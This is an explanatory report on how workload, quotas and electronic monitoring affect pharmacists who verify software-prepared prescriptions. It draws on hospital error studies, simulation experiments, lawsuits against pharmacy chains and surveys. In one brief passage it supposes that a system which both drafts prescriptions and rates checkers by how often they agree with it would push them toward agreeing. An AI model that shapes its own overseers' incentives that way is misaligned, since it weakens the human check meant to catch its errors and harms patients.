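# When AI monitors the people who check its work: quotas, workload and missed errors

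## What a human check is and how its quality is measured

A human check is a person's review of a machine's output, intended to stop the machine's errors before they do harm. The reviewer is also called a backstop. Hospitals, insurers, patent offices and software companies use such checks, and many employers also use software to measure how fast their staff work. A pharmacist, for example, can be checking a machine's output while software measures how fast the pharmacist works.

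An electronic prescription reaches a chain pharmacy in the United States with the doctor's directions in free text. Software rewrites the directions in standard wording for the label and calculates how long the supply will last. A pharmacist sees the result on screen and must approve it before the medicine leaves the shop. CVS Health describes a system of this kind in *The company was awarded a 2026 Newsweek AI Impact Award* (2026), in which language models interpret the directions, other software calculates the supply from the frequency, quantity and duration, and pharmacists keep the final clinical authority. The company has about 9,000 retail pharmacies, and it reports in *A prescription for supporting patient safety* that 90% of their data entry for electronic prescriptions is automated.

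A second system measures how fast the pharmacist works. Mostafavi (2026), a pharmacist who used to manage a busy chain store, writes in *Beyond Prescription Volume* that the number of prescriptions sold there could decide the manager's chance of a bonus. A pharmacist who paused verification to answer a hard question could worsen the store's record on promised waiting times. Mostafavi once called a prescriber about a patient taking both clopidogrel, which prevents clots, and the stomach drug omeprazole, and got the omeprazole changed. That call counted for little in a measure of prescriptions verified per hour. Mostafavi does not name the chain, and CVS Health's announcement covers only the software that prepares prescriptions, so the example of a desk with both systems is a composite.

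People who check faster usually miss more errors. How many more depends on how long a proper check takes, what happens to someone who falls behind, and whether anyone looks for missed errors. No published study appears to have tested an AI system that sets and enforces quotas for the professionals who verify its output. The evidence comes from workplaces and experiments that each contain some parts of this arrangement.

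### Software that makes the work and software that watches the checker

Verification means comparing an output with the evidence for it, then accepting, correcting or rejecting the output. In a pharmacy, the evidence is the original prescription, the patient's record and the pills. *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Staff enter the prescription, the computer produces a label, someone fetches the drug and counts it into a labelled bottle, and a pharmacist inspects the contents before releasing them. If the pharmacist finds an error, the preparation starts again. The comparison happens mostly in the pharmacist's head, so a computer can easily record only the click at the end, which is the same whether or not the pharmacist compared anything.

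In this sequence, AI can make the output, as when a language model drafts the label, or monitor the person who checks the output, by recording how long each approval takes. One system may do both jobs, or an employer may buy two systems from different suppliers that exchange no data. If one system does both, it could rate checkers partly by how often they agree with its output, which gives checkers who know this a reason to agree.

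UnitedHealth Group, in *Optum uses AI to foster a faster more connected pharmacy experience* (2025), describes image-recognition software that inspects the pills after automatic dispensers have filled a prescription. The software performs more than 5 million checks a month at Optum, the group's health services business. The company says these checks are in addition to the pharmacists' own verification, but also that the software spares pharmacists from manually reviewing 50,000 prescriptions a day. Both statements can be true only if the pharmacists now verify something narrower than before, so a human check can keep the same name even when it covers less.

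Zheng and colleagues presented three possible arrangements to a group of eight pharmacists: AI supervising the pharmacist, the pharmacist supervising the AI, and the pharmacist auditing the AI. In that study, supervision meant guarding against the wrong pills. Employers can also supervise workers' pace, through electronic monitoring or algorithmic management. Electronic monitoring automatically records a worker's pace, actions or results for managers to use. Algorithmic management goes further by using software to assign work, set targets, rate workers or trigger discipline. Neither needs AI in any strong sense, since a timestamp and a simple formula are enough.

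*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. Timing a pharmacist's checks doesn't affect the first condition, because the reject button still works. It can undermine the other three by leaving no time to open the patient's record, tiring the pharmacist, and putting those who check carefully at a disadvantage.

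### Workload, targets and being watched

People who complain about "pressure" at work may mean that they have too much to do, that they have a numerical target to meet, or that they know someone is recording them. These often occur together, but each can occur alone, and they call for different remedies.

High workload means having many items, or difficult ones, to check in the time available. It can arise without a manager, as when a pharmacist who owns the shop and works alone faces a long queue. Faas and colleagues ran workshops that nearly isolated workload from pressure by a manager, since nobody faced discipline for finishing late. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every answer one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

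A target is a number that someone else sets for a worker, usually for throughput, the number of items completed in a given time. A quota is a required number of items, or a required time per item, with consequences for missing it. A "productivity expectation" is the same target without formal consequences, though an employee may not feel much difference. Targets can constrain people even when work is light. For example, a pharmacist on a quiet afternoon may still have to clear each prescription within a fixed number of minutes. A workload cap, by contrast, limits how many items one person may check in a day.

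Employers can monitor workers without giving them a heavy workload or a target. California's *Business and Professions Code section 4113.7*, for example, forbids chain pharmacies to set quotas but allows them to evaluate a pharmacist's competence and performance, as long as they don't use a quota to do so. It defines a quota as a fixed number or formula against which the chain measures how often an individual pharmacist or technician performs licensed tasks. This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning because it does not require a penalty.

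Pharmacists seem to distinguish workload from quotas. UConn School of Pharmacy (2025) lists inadequate staffing, the use of performance metrics and workflow design as separate root causes of discontent. Zheng and colleagues likewise class the volume of prescriptions as a feature of the work environment and "workload expectations" as a feature of the organisation. The distinction also affects how to read the evidence, because a study that finds more errors on busy days has tested workload but not quotas. Such a study can't show what would happen if an employer removed the dashboard and the volume stayed the same.

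### Counting missed errors

The central measure of a check is its miss rate: the share of the errors present that the checker lets through. Suppose software prepares 1,000 prescriptions and 20 of them contain an error. At one pace the pharmacist catches 18 and misses 2, a miss rate of 10%. At a faster pace the pharmacist catches 15 and misses 5, and the miss rate is 25%. If the pharmacist fixes every error caught and spoils no correct prescription, the results look like this:

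| Pace | Errors caught | Errors missed | Miss rate | Prescriptions correct after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 18 of 20 | 2 | 10% | 99.8% |
| Faster | 15 of 20 | 5 | 25% | 99.5% |
| No check at all | 0 of 20 | 20 | 100% | 98.0% |

Overall accuracy, in the last column, falls by only 0.3 percentage points, while two and a half times as many patients go home with a faulty prescription. A manager who reads that column may reasonably think the extra speed did little harm. Overall accuracy mostly reflects how good the software is, because most items were right before anyone looked at them, so even a pharmacist who approved everything unread would score 98%.

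Measuring the quality of a check also requires the false-alarm rate, because a checker who rejected everything would miss nothing. A false alarm is a correct item that the checker stops or sends back. If the pharmacist in the example queried 49 of the 980 correct prescriptions, the false-alarm rate would be 5%, and each query would take up somebody's time. Approving takes seconds and querying takes minutes, so the easiest way to meet a time target is to query less, which tends to lower false alarms and raise misses. A manager who sees fewer phone calls to prescribers may conclude that the software has improved.

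Errors per item, the number of errors that get past the check divided by the number of items, is the figure that matters most to patients, but it mixes the machine's performance with the checker's. Suppose the software improves until only 5 prescriptions in 1,000 contain an error, while the pharmacist becomes less careful and the miss rate rises to 40%. Two errors per 1,000 still get out, the same as at the slower pace above, but the check is much weaker. If the software then starts making more errors, more of them will reach patients than if the pharmacist had stayed careful.

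Errors per shift add a further complication, because they rise with volume even when care is constant:

missed errors per shift = items per shift × share of items with an error × miss rate

If a pharmacist checks 300 prescriptions a shift, 2% of them are faulty and the pharmacist misses 10% of the faulty ones, an average of 0.6 errors get through per shift. At 600 prescriptions and the same miss rate, 1.2 errors get through, so the pharmacist is responsible for twice as many errors despite checking each prescription just as carefully. If the faster pace also raises the miss rate to 25%, 3 errors get through. This is five times the original number, with a doubling due to volume and the rest due to poorer checking. Only the poorer checking harms patients as a group, because 1.2 errors would also have got through if the same 600 prescriptions had been spread over two shifts at the original miss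 rate. A rise in errors per shift therefore doesn't prove that people check worse when they are busy. To show that, a researcher has to divide the number of missed errors by the number of items checked, or preferably by the number of errors that were there to find.

### Why employers seldom know the miss rate

Pace is easy to record because the software that presents each item can log when the checker opened and closed it. But a missed error at first looks exactly like a correct approval. It is discovered only if a patient, a nurse or a colleague later notices something wrong, traces it to the check and reports it.

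Most medication errors go unreported. Incident reporting captures around 1% of medication administration errors in hospitals, according to *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*. *Beyond Human Error* cites a systematic review of intensive care that found 0.95 medication errors per patient per day when researchers observed directly, and as few as 0.02 when they relied on voluntary reports. These figures cover many kinds of mistake besides errors that a pharmacist missed, so they do not apply directly to pharmacists' checks, but they suggest how far a reported number can fall below the real one.

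California has required community pharmacies to report medication errors since September 2025. The state's Board of Pharmacy had earlier estimated 5 million pharmacy errors a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Picking up a prescription?* (2023). The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Semi-Annual Report* (2026) counted 9,653 reports up to the end of December, from fewer than half of the 5,361 registered pharmacies. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Executive Officer Report* (2026) gives 8,911 events for the following three months. At that rate, a year's total would be well under 1% of the Board's estimate. The estimate may be too high, and only 83.3% of the pharmacies that should have registered had done so, but a gap that size is hard to explain unless many errors go unreported.

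Even if pharmacies reported every medication error, the reports would not give a miss rate, which is the share of errors that the check fails to catch. California's *Business and Professions Code* does not count a mistake as a medication error if the pharmacy corrects it before dispensing. The state therefore counts only missed errors, and a miss rate also requires the number caught. Zheng and colleagues give a dispensing error rate of around 1.5% of prescriptions, which has the same limitation. It means that around 15 prescriptions per 1,000 are still faulty after the pharmacist's check. Before the check, there would have been about 150 if pharmacists catch 90% of errors, or about 30 if they catch half.

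There is even less information about working conditions. The Californian reporting form has an optional question on staffing, and about one report in eight includes an answer. Of those reports, 83.3% listed regular staffing and 15.5% listed less staff than usual. It is hard to tell from these figures whether short-staffed shifts are more dangerous, because nobody has compared the reports with the number of prescriptions pharmacies filled on each kind of shift.

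Pharmacies do have one record of the errors they catch, the near-miss rate. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes a near miss as an error that staff catch and send back for correction before it reaches the patient, and treats the rate as a crucial safety measure. But the rate can mislead on its own. In the worked example, it falls from 18 to 15 per 1,000 when the pharmacist speeds up and catches fewer errors. An employer who takes the drop to mean that the drafts contain fewer errors will record the faster pace as an improvement in safety.

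To learn a checker's miss rate, an employer has to test for it. A second person can re-check a sample of approved items, but that person will miss some errors too, so the estimate will be too low. Alternatively, the employer can plant known mistakes in the work, called seeded errors, and count how many the checker finds. Both methods need many errors to give a reliable estimate. A pharmacist who misses a quarter of errors would, by chance, miss two or fewer in about one of every eleven batches of 20, and so look like the careful checker in the table. At 300 prescriptions a shift with 2% faulty, it takes more than three shifts to encounter 20 errors. By contrast, the employer can measure the same pharmacist's speed to the second within the first morning.

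## Hospital pharmacists: orders verified per shift and errors missed

Hospital pharmacists spend much of a shift checking doctors' orders, and the computer counts how many each pharmacist verifies, so researchers can compare busy shifts with quiet ones. These studies test little besides the effect of workload. Doctors write the orders without AI drafts, and targets come up only in one set of interviews with retail pharmacists.

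### What a pharmacist does with an order

A doctor, or a nurse on the doctor's behalf, enters the order in the hospital's computer system, and the pharmacist receives it almost at once. The pharmacist first checks the order against the patient's details. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* lists kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other medicines as the relevant ones. The pharmacist then checks the order's dose, route, frequency and duration. The two checks depend on each other because a normal dose can be an overdose for someone whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. If something looks wrong, the pharmacist contacts the prescriber. Otherwise the pharmacist approves the order, and the pharmacy or a dispensing cabinet on the ward releases the drug. Inspectors of American hospitals expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order in advance,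 with exceptions for emergencies.

Hatfield (2012) timed pharmacists in four inpatient pharmacies of one Houston-area hospital group for *The Impact of Computerized Provider Order Entry (CPOE) on Medication Order Processing*. Pharmacists spent about 48 minutes of each hour processing and distributing orders and under 4 minutes on clinical tasks where doctors ordered electronically, compared with about 45 and 5 minutes where they did not. At 48 minutes an hour, a pharmacist who verifies 200 orders in an eight-hour shift has at most 115 seconds for each order, and one who verifies 400 has at most about 58 seconds.

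### The Houston study

Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, examined order verification at a large medical centre in Houston from July 2011 to June 2012. In that period, 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders. Staff filed 92 voluntary reports of errors that pharmacists had let through, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. A journal article on the study followed in September 2015.

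The error rate rose with the average number of orders verified per pharmacist per shift (p = 0.007, so a pattern this strong would rarely arise by chance alone). It also varied with the type of shift, the type of day and the number of pharmacists on duty. Pharmacists' age, degree and years in practice made no statistically significant difference. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015) quotes the researchers as saying that risk was highest above 400 orders per shift. They did not propose 400 as a safe limit, and called for further studies to find a maximum number of orders per hour.

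Pharmacists can often find these errors only by looking beyond the order. According to the trade magazine Pharmacy Times, the drug most often involved was pneumococcal vaccine, which accounted for 13% of errors because it was ordered twice. Other errors involved the antibiotic piperacillin/tazobactam, when the patient had an allergy or the dose was wrong.

### Errors per shift or errors per order

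Pharmacy Times also gives error rates for three levels of workload: 2.58 "per 100 shifts" when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above 400. These figures cannot refer to shifts worked by individual pharmacists, because the overall rate would then be lower than the rate in every group. At about 250 orders a shift, 1,887,751 orders make about 7,550 shifts, and 92 errors in 7,550 shifts is 1.2 per 100. Even an overall rate of 2.58 would require an average of about 530 orders a shift, which falls in the top group.

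Two other units fit the totals. A "shift" may mean a shift of the whole pharmacy, with several pharmacists on duty. Three shifts a day for 366 days make 1,098 shifts, so 92 errors would be 8.4 per 100 shifts, which is within the range of the three figures. This reading would also match how Gorbach measured workload, as an average across the pharmacists on a shift.

The magazine may instead have mislabeled figures that were errors per 100,000 orders. The figures would fit if pharmacists verified between 61% and 73% of all orders on shifts in the lowest group. This is plausible because fifty pharmacists working 230 shifts a year would average 164 orders a shift, though some may have worked part time or spent shifts on other duties. The same article gives rates by severity without a unit: 1.01 for near misses, 3.76 for errors that reached the patient and 0.11 for errors that caused harm. These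 add up to 4.88, so they must be per 100,000 orders, and they correspond to 19, 71 and 2 reports. The researchers evidently used that unit for at least one breakdown.

| Unit of the three figures | Fit with the totals | Errors per order at 201–400 orders, compared with 100–200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 shifts of one pharmacist | Impossible: overall rate would be about 1.2 | – |
| 100 shifts of the whole pharmacy | Possible: overall rate would be 8.4 | About 1.6 times as high with equal staffing |
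| 100,000 orders | Possible if most orders fell in the lowest group | 3.3 times as high |

The published summaries don't make clear whether errors were counted per 100,000 orders or per shift of the whole pharmacy. The unit affects how much worse the checking became, and perhaps whether it became worse at all. If the unit is 100,000 orders, a pharmacist in the middle group let through more than three times as many reported errors per order as one in the lowest group. If the unit is a shift, much of the increase comes from volume. Going from 150 orders per pharmacist to 300 doubles the opportunities for error, so poorer checking could explain only the remaining factor of 1.6. If the busier shifts also had twice as many pharmacists on duty, the pharmacy would have handled four times as many orders with 3.3 times as many errors, and the rate per order would have fallen slightly. The study therefore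 supports a link between heavy shifts and reported errors more firmly than it supports any particular loss of care per order.

### What 92 voluntary reports can show

The Houston figures count only reported errors, and a rough calculation suggests there may have been many others. *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors* (2021) cites studies of several hospitals that found 8.8 to 14.7 prescribing errors per 100 orders. At the lower rate, the Houston orders would have contained about 166,000 errors, and pharmacists would have had to catch more than 99.9% of them to miss only 92.

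Pharmacy Times (2003) reports a higher average miss rate, about 5%, in studies that add artificial errors to simulated pharmacy orders. Five per cent of 166,000 is 8,300, and 92 reports would be about 1% of that. This estimate is crude, because many prescribing errors are trivial and the Houston doctors may have made fewer of them. But if staff report around one miss in a hundred, the whole difference between the lowest and middle groups could arise from their reporting 1% of misses on quiet shifts and 3.3% on busy ones.

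Nobody knows whether reporting varied that much, or in which direction. Staff on a busy shift may have no time to file a report, which would hide some of the effect of workload. But busy shifts may also have more nurses and doctors around to notice a mistake. Reporting also depends on management. Galt, Fuji and colleagues (2019), in *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, analysed a 2008 survey of Nebraska pharmacists and found a strong correlation (r = 0.74) between incentives to report errors and reports to outside agencies. The pharmacists blamed workload for most errors and near misses, but only 24.4% of those invited replied, and people who make a mistake on a hectic day may blame workload whether or not it was the cause.

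The Houston reports were also concentrated among certain pharmacists. Thirty-one of the 50 had at least one reported error. If the 92 reports had been distributed at random among 50 people with equal workloads, about 42 would have had at least one. Some pharmacists may have worked more hours, checked less carefully, or had colleagues who were more willing to report them.

Even with complete reporting, busy shifts differ from quiet ones in more than the number of orders. In Houston, according to Pharmacy Times, error rates were highest in the evening and lowest at night, and higher on weekdays than on weekends. New admissions, harder cases, tired staff and interruptions can all accompany high volume. To isolate the effect of volume, a hospital would have to vary the number of orders per pharmacist while keeping these other conditions the same, but the Houston researchers only reviewed past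 records.

A hospital can find some missed errors without waiting for someone to report them. ECRI's *Pharmacotherapy Alerting System Reduces Order-Verification Errors* (2013) describes a 900-bed hospital where software examined each order after a pharmacist had verified it. When the software detected abnormal values that might mean an error, it sent an alert, and the pharmacist got feedback soon afterwards. This made verification more accurate. Such monitoring records mistakes instead of speed, but it finds only errors for which someone has written a rule.

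### Simulated checks with known errors

Experiments with planted errors avoid the reporting problem. In *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task* (2002), Reilley, Grasha and Schafer trained 102 college-aged people to look for errors in simulated prescriptions. Participants had two hours to check either 72 or 120 prescriptions, an average of 100 or 60 seconds each. The faster pace is close to the pace of the 400-order shift in Hatfield's timings.

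Participants were modestly worse at detecting errors at the faster pace. Those under the higher workload varied widely in the share of errors they found and had trouble with data-entry mistakes. Yet the extra work had no significant effect on their mood or on how heavy they rated the workload in a standard questionnaire. If pharmacists react the same way, an employer can't rely on them to complain when the pace begins to affect their checking.

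An earlier experiment did not find more errors at the faster pace. Grasha and Schell (2001), in *Psychosocial Factors, Workload, and Human Error in a Simulated Pharmacy Dispensing Task*, gave participants 70 or 80 minutes to fill 42 simulated orders. The slower pace was one of the predictors of data-entry errors. The conflict with the later result is less direct than it seems, because participants were preparing orders rather than checking them, and the faster group had 100 seconds per order, the same as the slow group in the checking experiment. The slower group's extra 14 seconds per order may have made no useful difference.

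Both experiments simulated the work, and the larger one trained its checkers for the study, so it is unclear how far professional experience protects against workload. Family (2013), in *The effects of mental workload on medicines safety*, had 104 community pharmacists and 93 pharmacy students perform the final accuracy check on dispensed items. Participants worked with or without distractions, or on one task or two at once, while Family measured their mental workload and the errors they found. High mental workload was associated with finding fewer errors, but only among the students. Distractions increased mental workload but did not affect error detection in either group. In interviews, pharmacists and students said that sources of mental workload included targets, lack of control over their work and difficulty reaching prescribers.

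The null result for qualified pharmacists is the best evidence against a simple rule that more pressure leads to more missed errors. It also makes the decline among Reilley's college-aged participants a poor guide to the size of the effect in a hospital. Still, pharmacists in an experiment check items for a limited time and know that a researcher is measuring their accuracy. In a diary study of 40 pharmacists at work, Family found that mental workload was exceptionally high at particular times of day, and an experiment may not reproduce those peaks or the hours before them.

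Pharmacists can also miss errors for reasons unrelated to pace. In *Pharmacist recognition of and adherence to medication-use policies and safety practices* (2007), Saad, Sweet and colleagues gave pharmacists simulated orders with known problems. The pharmacists generally dealt correctly with drugs that the hospital had restricted, but were less able to recognise and act on safety problems. The most common obstacles were uncertainty about who was responsible for the problem and a belief that it mattered little. A lighter workload would not remove either obstacle. Monitoring their own work can also help pharmacists. Pharmacy Times (2002), summarising Grasha's research, reports 21% fewer errors when they did so periodically.

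### Errors that leave real pharmacies

Observers in working pharmacies have found far more errors than voluntary reports would suggest. Flynn, Dorris and colleagues (2002) sent investigators into community pharmacies to compare the contents and labels of prescriptions with the doctors' orders. Many of the prescriptions were finished and waiting for collection. A pharmacist confirmed each error and corrected it before the patient received the medicine. In these early results, 91 of 5,784 prescriptions (1.57%) were wrong. *Errors Originating in Hospital and Health-System Outpatient Pharmacies* (Straka, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2017) cites the final count from 50 pharmacies, which was 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions (1.7%).

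An error rate of 1.7% in finished prescriptions is hard to reconcile with a miss rate of 5%. If pharmacists miss one error in 20, about a third of all prescriptions must have been wrong before the check, which seems far too many. Either pharmacists at work miss a much larger share of errors than people in simulations do, or the observers counted things that a pharmacist wouldn't have stopped. The second explanation is probably partly right, because labels accounted for 58% of the errors in the early results.

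The measured error rate can vary greatly with the choice of prescriptions and the definition of an error. Flynn, Barker and Berger (2009), in *Dispensing errors and counseling quality in 100 pharmacies*, had trained shoppers take prescriptions for a few selected drugs to chain pharmacies, and 22% were filled with an error. National estimates are still usually based on a lower rate. In an October 2024 policy statement, the American Public Health Association applied a rate of 1.5% to the prescriptions dispensed in 2022 and estimated 67.5 million errors. It described the data on how work pressure affects dispensing errors as limited.

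Malone, Abarca and colleagues (2007), in *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics*, surveyed community pharmacies in 18 American metropolitan areas and combined the answers with insurance claims, which show when a patient has received two drugs that can interact dangerously. Pharmacies with a higher workload per pharmacist dispensed more of these combinations. The claims have a clear advantage over the Houston data because they record the combinations whether or not anyone noticed a problem. But some combinations were deliberate, with a doctor watching for side effects, and busy pharmacies may differ from quiet ones in their patients and software.

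Comparing the same hospitals over time removes some of those differences. Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020) followed two large medical centres in Taiwan from 2012 to 2018 in *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*. The centres had about 394 pharmacists and 464,000 prescriptions a month. The study measured how many corrections pharmacists suggested to prescribers per 10,000 prescriptions, so higher volume alone could not raise the figure. For each additional prescription per pharmacist per working day, the rate of suggestions was about 3% lower in 2012–2015 and 2% lower in 2016–2018. If doctors made mistakes equally often in busy and quiet months, pharmacists missed more of them in the busy months.

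Some of the missing suggestions concerned problems that software had already flagged, such as allergies and drug interactions. Suggestions of this type fell by about 4% per additional prescription in the earlier period and 1% in the later one. Pharmacists still need time to investigate an automatic warning and propose an alternative. However, the hospitals were also improving their software during these years, so better warnings may account for part of the increase in suggestions as the average load fell from 53 prescriptions a day to 47.

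Each additional prescription per day was associated with about 3% fewer recorded dispensing errors per prescription in 2012–2015, but about 1% more in 2016–2018. The earlier result is more likely to reflect a change in reporting than greater accuracy under heavier workloads. The two hospitals had identical reporting systems and almost the same workload, at 51 and 52 prescriptions per pharmacist per day. One recorded 13 dispensing errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other recorded 1, even though both deducted points from pharmacists' evaluations for unreported errors.

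## Chain pharmacies: performance quotas and the laws against them

Unlike the hospitals studied, retail pharmacy chains set targets for the pharmacists who check prescriptions, time their work by computer, and tie pay and discipline to the results. The effect on errors is harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and surveys, neither of which shows what share of errors pharmacists miss.

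### Labor standards, queues and alarms

The Justice Department's *Consolidated Complaint in Intervention* (2024), filed against CVS in a federal court in Rhode Island, describes the chain's targets in detail. Hillary Estright, a pharmacist who had managed a CVS pharmacy in Tennessee, began the case, according to Insurance Journal's *CVS Accused of Illegal Opioid Dispensing in Whistleblower Suit* (2024). The suit concerns controlled substances, drugs such as opioids whose sale the law restricts, but the targets it describes also applied to ordinary prescriptions. CVS disputes the allegations. A spokesperson called the suit "misguided" in Fierce Healthcare's *DOJ sues CVS, alleging it knowingly filled unlawful opioid prescriptions*, and in April 2025 the company moved to dismiss most of the claims, according to Mealey's *CVS* (2025).

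The government alleges that CVS's head office timed a select group of pharmacists and used those who met their performance targets as the benchmark for how long each task should take. The resulting "labor standards" covered filling prescriptions, giving vaccinations, counselling patients and other tasks. CVS then set each store's budget of staff hours by applying the standards to the number of prescriptions it expected the store to fill. It allegedly never checked whether the pharmacists it timed were doing everything the law required. If some of them were fast because they skipped a step, the standard would leave no time for that step, and colleagues who still took it would fall behind.

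Executives set the staffing budget separately. When it didn't cover the hours in the model, CVS allegedly raised the number of prescriptions it expected staff to fill per hour. Suppose a store fills 300 prescriptions a day and the standard allows two minutes of a pharmacist's time for each, or ten hours in all. If head office will pay for only seven and a half hours, the standard has to fall to a minute and a half. Each prescription then gets a quarter less time, even though no pharmacist has been given a personal quota.

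During the shift, the computer displayed a "triage queue" of tasks, each with an allotted time. When a customer wanted a prescription within fifteen minutes, the entry turned yellow as the deadline approached. Once the deadline passed, it went to the top of the screen in red, regardless of what else was in the queue or how many people were on duty. The complaint describes five measures that affected reviews or pay:

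| Measure | What it compares | Whom CVS allegedly judged by it |
|---|---|---|
| "Script count to budget" | Prescriptions filled with the number head office expected | Pharmacists, pharmacy managers and field managers |
| Triage queue | Tasks finished in the allotted time with all tasks | Stores and pharmacists |
| Red alarms | Promised times with actual times | Pharmacists and other staff |
| Customer surveys | Satisfaction, including with waiting times | Pharmacists and field managers |
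| "Management-controlled profit to budget" | Profit with the company's expectation | Field managers |

Pharmacists who filled more prescriptions than expected got better reviews and higher bonuses, while those who went home with tasks still in the queue risked a lower review or discipline. A store that filled fewer prescriptions than expected could lose staff hours, which left the remaining staff with less time for each prescription. After 2012 the prescription count nominally excluded controlled substances, but investigating a suspicious opioid prescription still left a pharmacist with less time for the prescriptions that counted.

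The government made similar allegations against Walgreens in January 2025. Under one metric, "Verify By Promise Time", pharmacists had 15 minutes to fill a prescription for a customer waiting in the store, according to NBC News' *DOJ sues Walgreens, alleging it 'knowingly' filled millions of prescriptions*. Chains have also scored tasks that involve no checking. Advisory Board's *Pharmacists are feeling overwhelmed. Is that jeopardizing patient safety?*, a summary of 2020 New York Times reporting, lists enrolling patients in automatic refills, switching them to 30- or 90-day supplies and contacting doctors for new refills. Targets for these tasks can weaken checking by leaving pharmacists less time for it.

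### Which checks pharmacists dropped

Some admissions in the CVS complaint identify the step that pharmacists skipped, which makes them more useful than general complaints about stress. Many American states keep a database of the controlled substances each patient has obtained, so that pharmacists can see whether someone is getting opioids from several doctors. One CVS supervisor acknowledged that most pharmacists were not checking it, and another blamed "the timeliness requirements". A pharmacist told the company's ethics line that they often clicked past computer alerts about dangerous drug combinations to keep up with the prescriptions waiting for verification.

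A district leader also admitted that pharmacists recorded calls to prescribers that they had never made. If true, this is direct evidence that a log of completed checks can be false, and an employer who audited only the log would have found nothing wrong. But the government's lawyers selected these examples to support their case, and they don't show how often pharmacists skipped steps or how many bad prescriptions those steps would have stopped.

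The complaint does include one count of errors, from Oklahoma's pharmacy board, which fined CVS in July 2020 over inadequate staffing and dispensing errors at four pharmacies. At one of them, the board's investigators had found 66 errors in 305 prescriptions, or nearly 22%. That is more than ten times the 1.7% that Flynn and colleagues observed across 50 pharmacies. But one store in a disciplinary case doesn't reliably represent a chain with thousands of others, and the effect of targets can't be separated from that of short staffing using this count.

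According to the government, CVS's compliance staff recommended a checklist for certain high-risk opioids, but the company decided not to require it after estimating that the extra labor would cost $11 million.

### How far AI sets the pace

The software in the CVS complaint needs only an expected number of prescriptions, a table of standard times and a clock. The government's account of staffing and metrics does not mention AI. In Healthcare Brew's *Retail pharmacy leaders reflect on the first half of 2026* (2026), executives at Walmart and Albertsons described automation as a way to relieve pharmacists of routine tasks. None of the executives interviewed, who included one from CVS, described AI that sets pharmacists' pace.

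AI is better documented in preparing the work that pharmacists check than in monitoring pharmacists. CVS, for example, uses language models to interpret doctors' directions. Chains may also use machine learning, without announcing it, to forecast demand or to move verification between stores. But the public evidence on chains so far concerns quotas that people set and ordinary software enforces.

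### What the surveys asked

The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *Pharmacy Workplace Practices Survey Preliminary Analysis & Results* is unusually open about its questions and limitations. In April 2024 the College, which regulates pharmacists in the Canadian province, invited all 9,608 pharmacists, technicians and students on its register to answer anonymously, and 2,199 (23%) replied. The first question on pressure was whether respondents faced, or had faced in the past three months, regular pressure or direction to work within a limited time or to meet a quota, financial target or labour-based metric. In corporate and franchised pharmacies 51% said yes, compared with 24% in independent ones.

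The College also asked whether such pressure had forced respondents to "compromise patient safety and/or fail to meet practice standards", and 37% of those in corporate pharmacies and 24% of those in independent ones said yes. A pharmacist could truthfully say yes after skipping a conversation with a patient, even without missing an error. A third question asked whether they had ever "observed or experienced" pressure that resulted in direct harm to patients, and 38% of corporate respondents and 24% of independent ones said they had. Several colleagues may have been reporting the same mistake. Neither of these questions had a time limit, so some pharmacists in independent shops may have been describing an earlier job at a chain.

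The College warned that people who had felt pressure were probably more likely to reply. Across all workplaces, 31% of respondents said they had compromised safety or standards. If none of the 7,409 people who did not reply had done so, the true share would be about 7%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the 31% figure is weak evidence about pharmacists in general.

Targets for other services were more common than targets for dispensing. In corporate pharmacies, 48% of respondents reported pressure to complete a certain number or value of medication reviews, and 25% reported pressure to dispense a certain number or value of prescriptions. The possible answers included time limits for vaccinations and for adapting prescriptions, but not for verifying prescriptions, so the survey can't show how many pharmacists have to check prescriptions within a time limit.

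American surveys have similar problems. *Is there a principal-agent problem* (Bounthavong, 2026) reports that in a 2020 survey of Ohio community pharmacists, 82% agreed or strongly agreed that their bosses pressed them to satisfy requirements that "may interfere with safe patient care". Because of the word "may", a pharmacist could agree without knowing of a single error. Gianutsos (2025), in a review of pharmacy working conditions, cites a California State Board of Pharmacy survey in which 91% of chain pharmacists said they lacked the staff for adequate patient care, but that question was about workload rather than targets.

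The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 362* (2021), which banned quotas in chain pharmacies, cites a survey with a more direct question, in which 83% of pharmacists said performance metrics had contributed to dispensing errors. The bill gives neither the number of respondents nor the response rate. Bounthavong also cites a survey of Florida community pharmacists, in which over 57% named staffing issues as the biggest contributor to stress at work and 31% named predetermined metrics. These pharmacists apparently saw quotas as a problem, but a smaller one than understaffing.

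Pharmacists can report which steps they skip and whether they feel able to refuse a prescription. They are less able to count the errors they miss, because they may never hear about them. According to Advisory Board, one pharmacist told South Carolina's board of two misfilled prescriptions in three years before staffing cuts and 10 to 12 a year afterwards "that are caught". The increase is large, but it is one person's recollection. Fear of punishment can also keep staff from reporting errors they discover. A respondent in British Columbia said that managers had told staff not to report serious errors.

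### The chains' reply

The National Association of Chain Drug Stores, the industry's trade group, told the New York Times that it was wrong to assume "direct cause-and-effect relationships" between errors and pharmacists' workload (Anderson, *Walgreens cuts pharmacist performance metrics*). CVS and Walgreens said their metrics were meant to improve care, not to penalise pharmacists. CVS also said in early 2020 that it had halved the number of metrics over 18 months.

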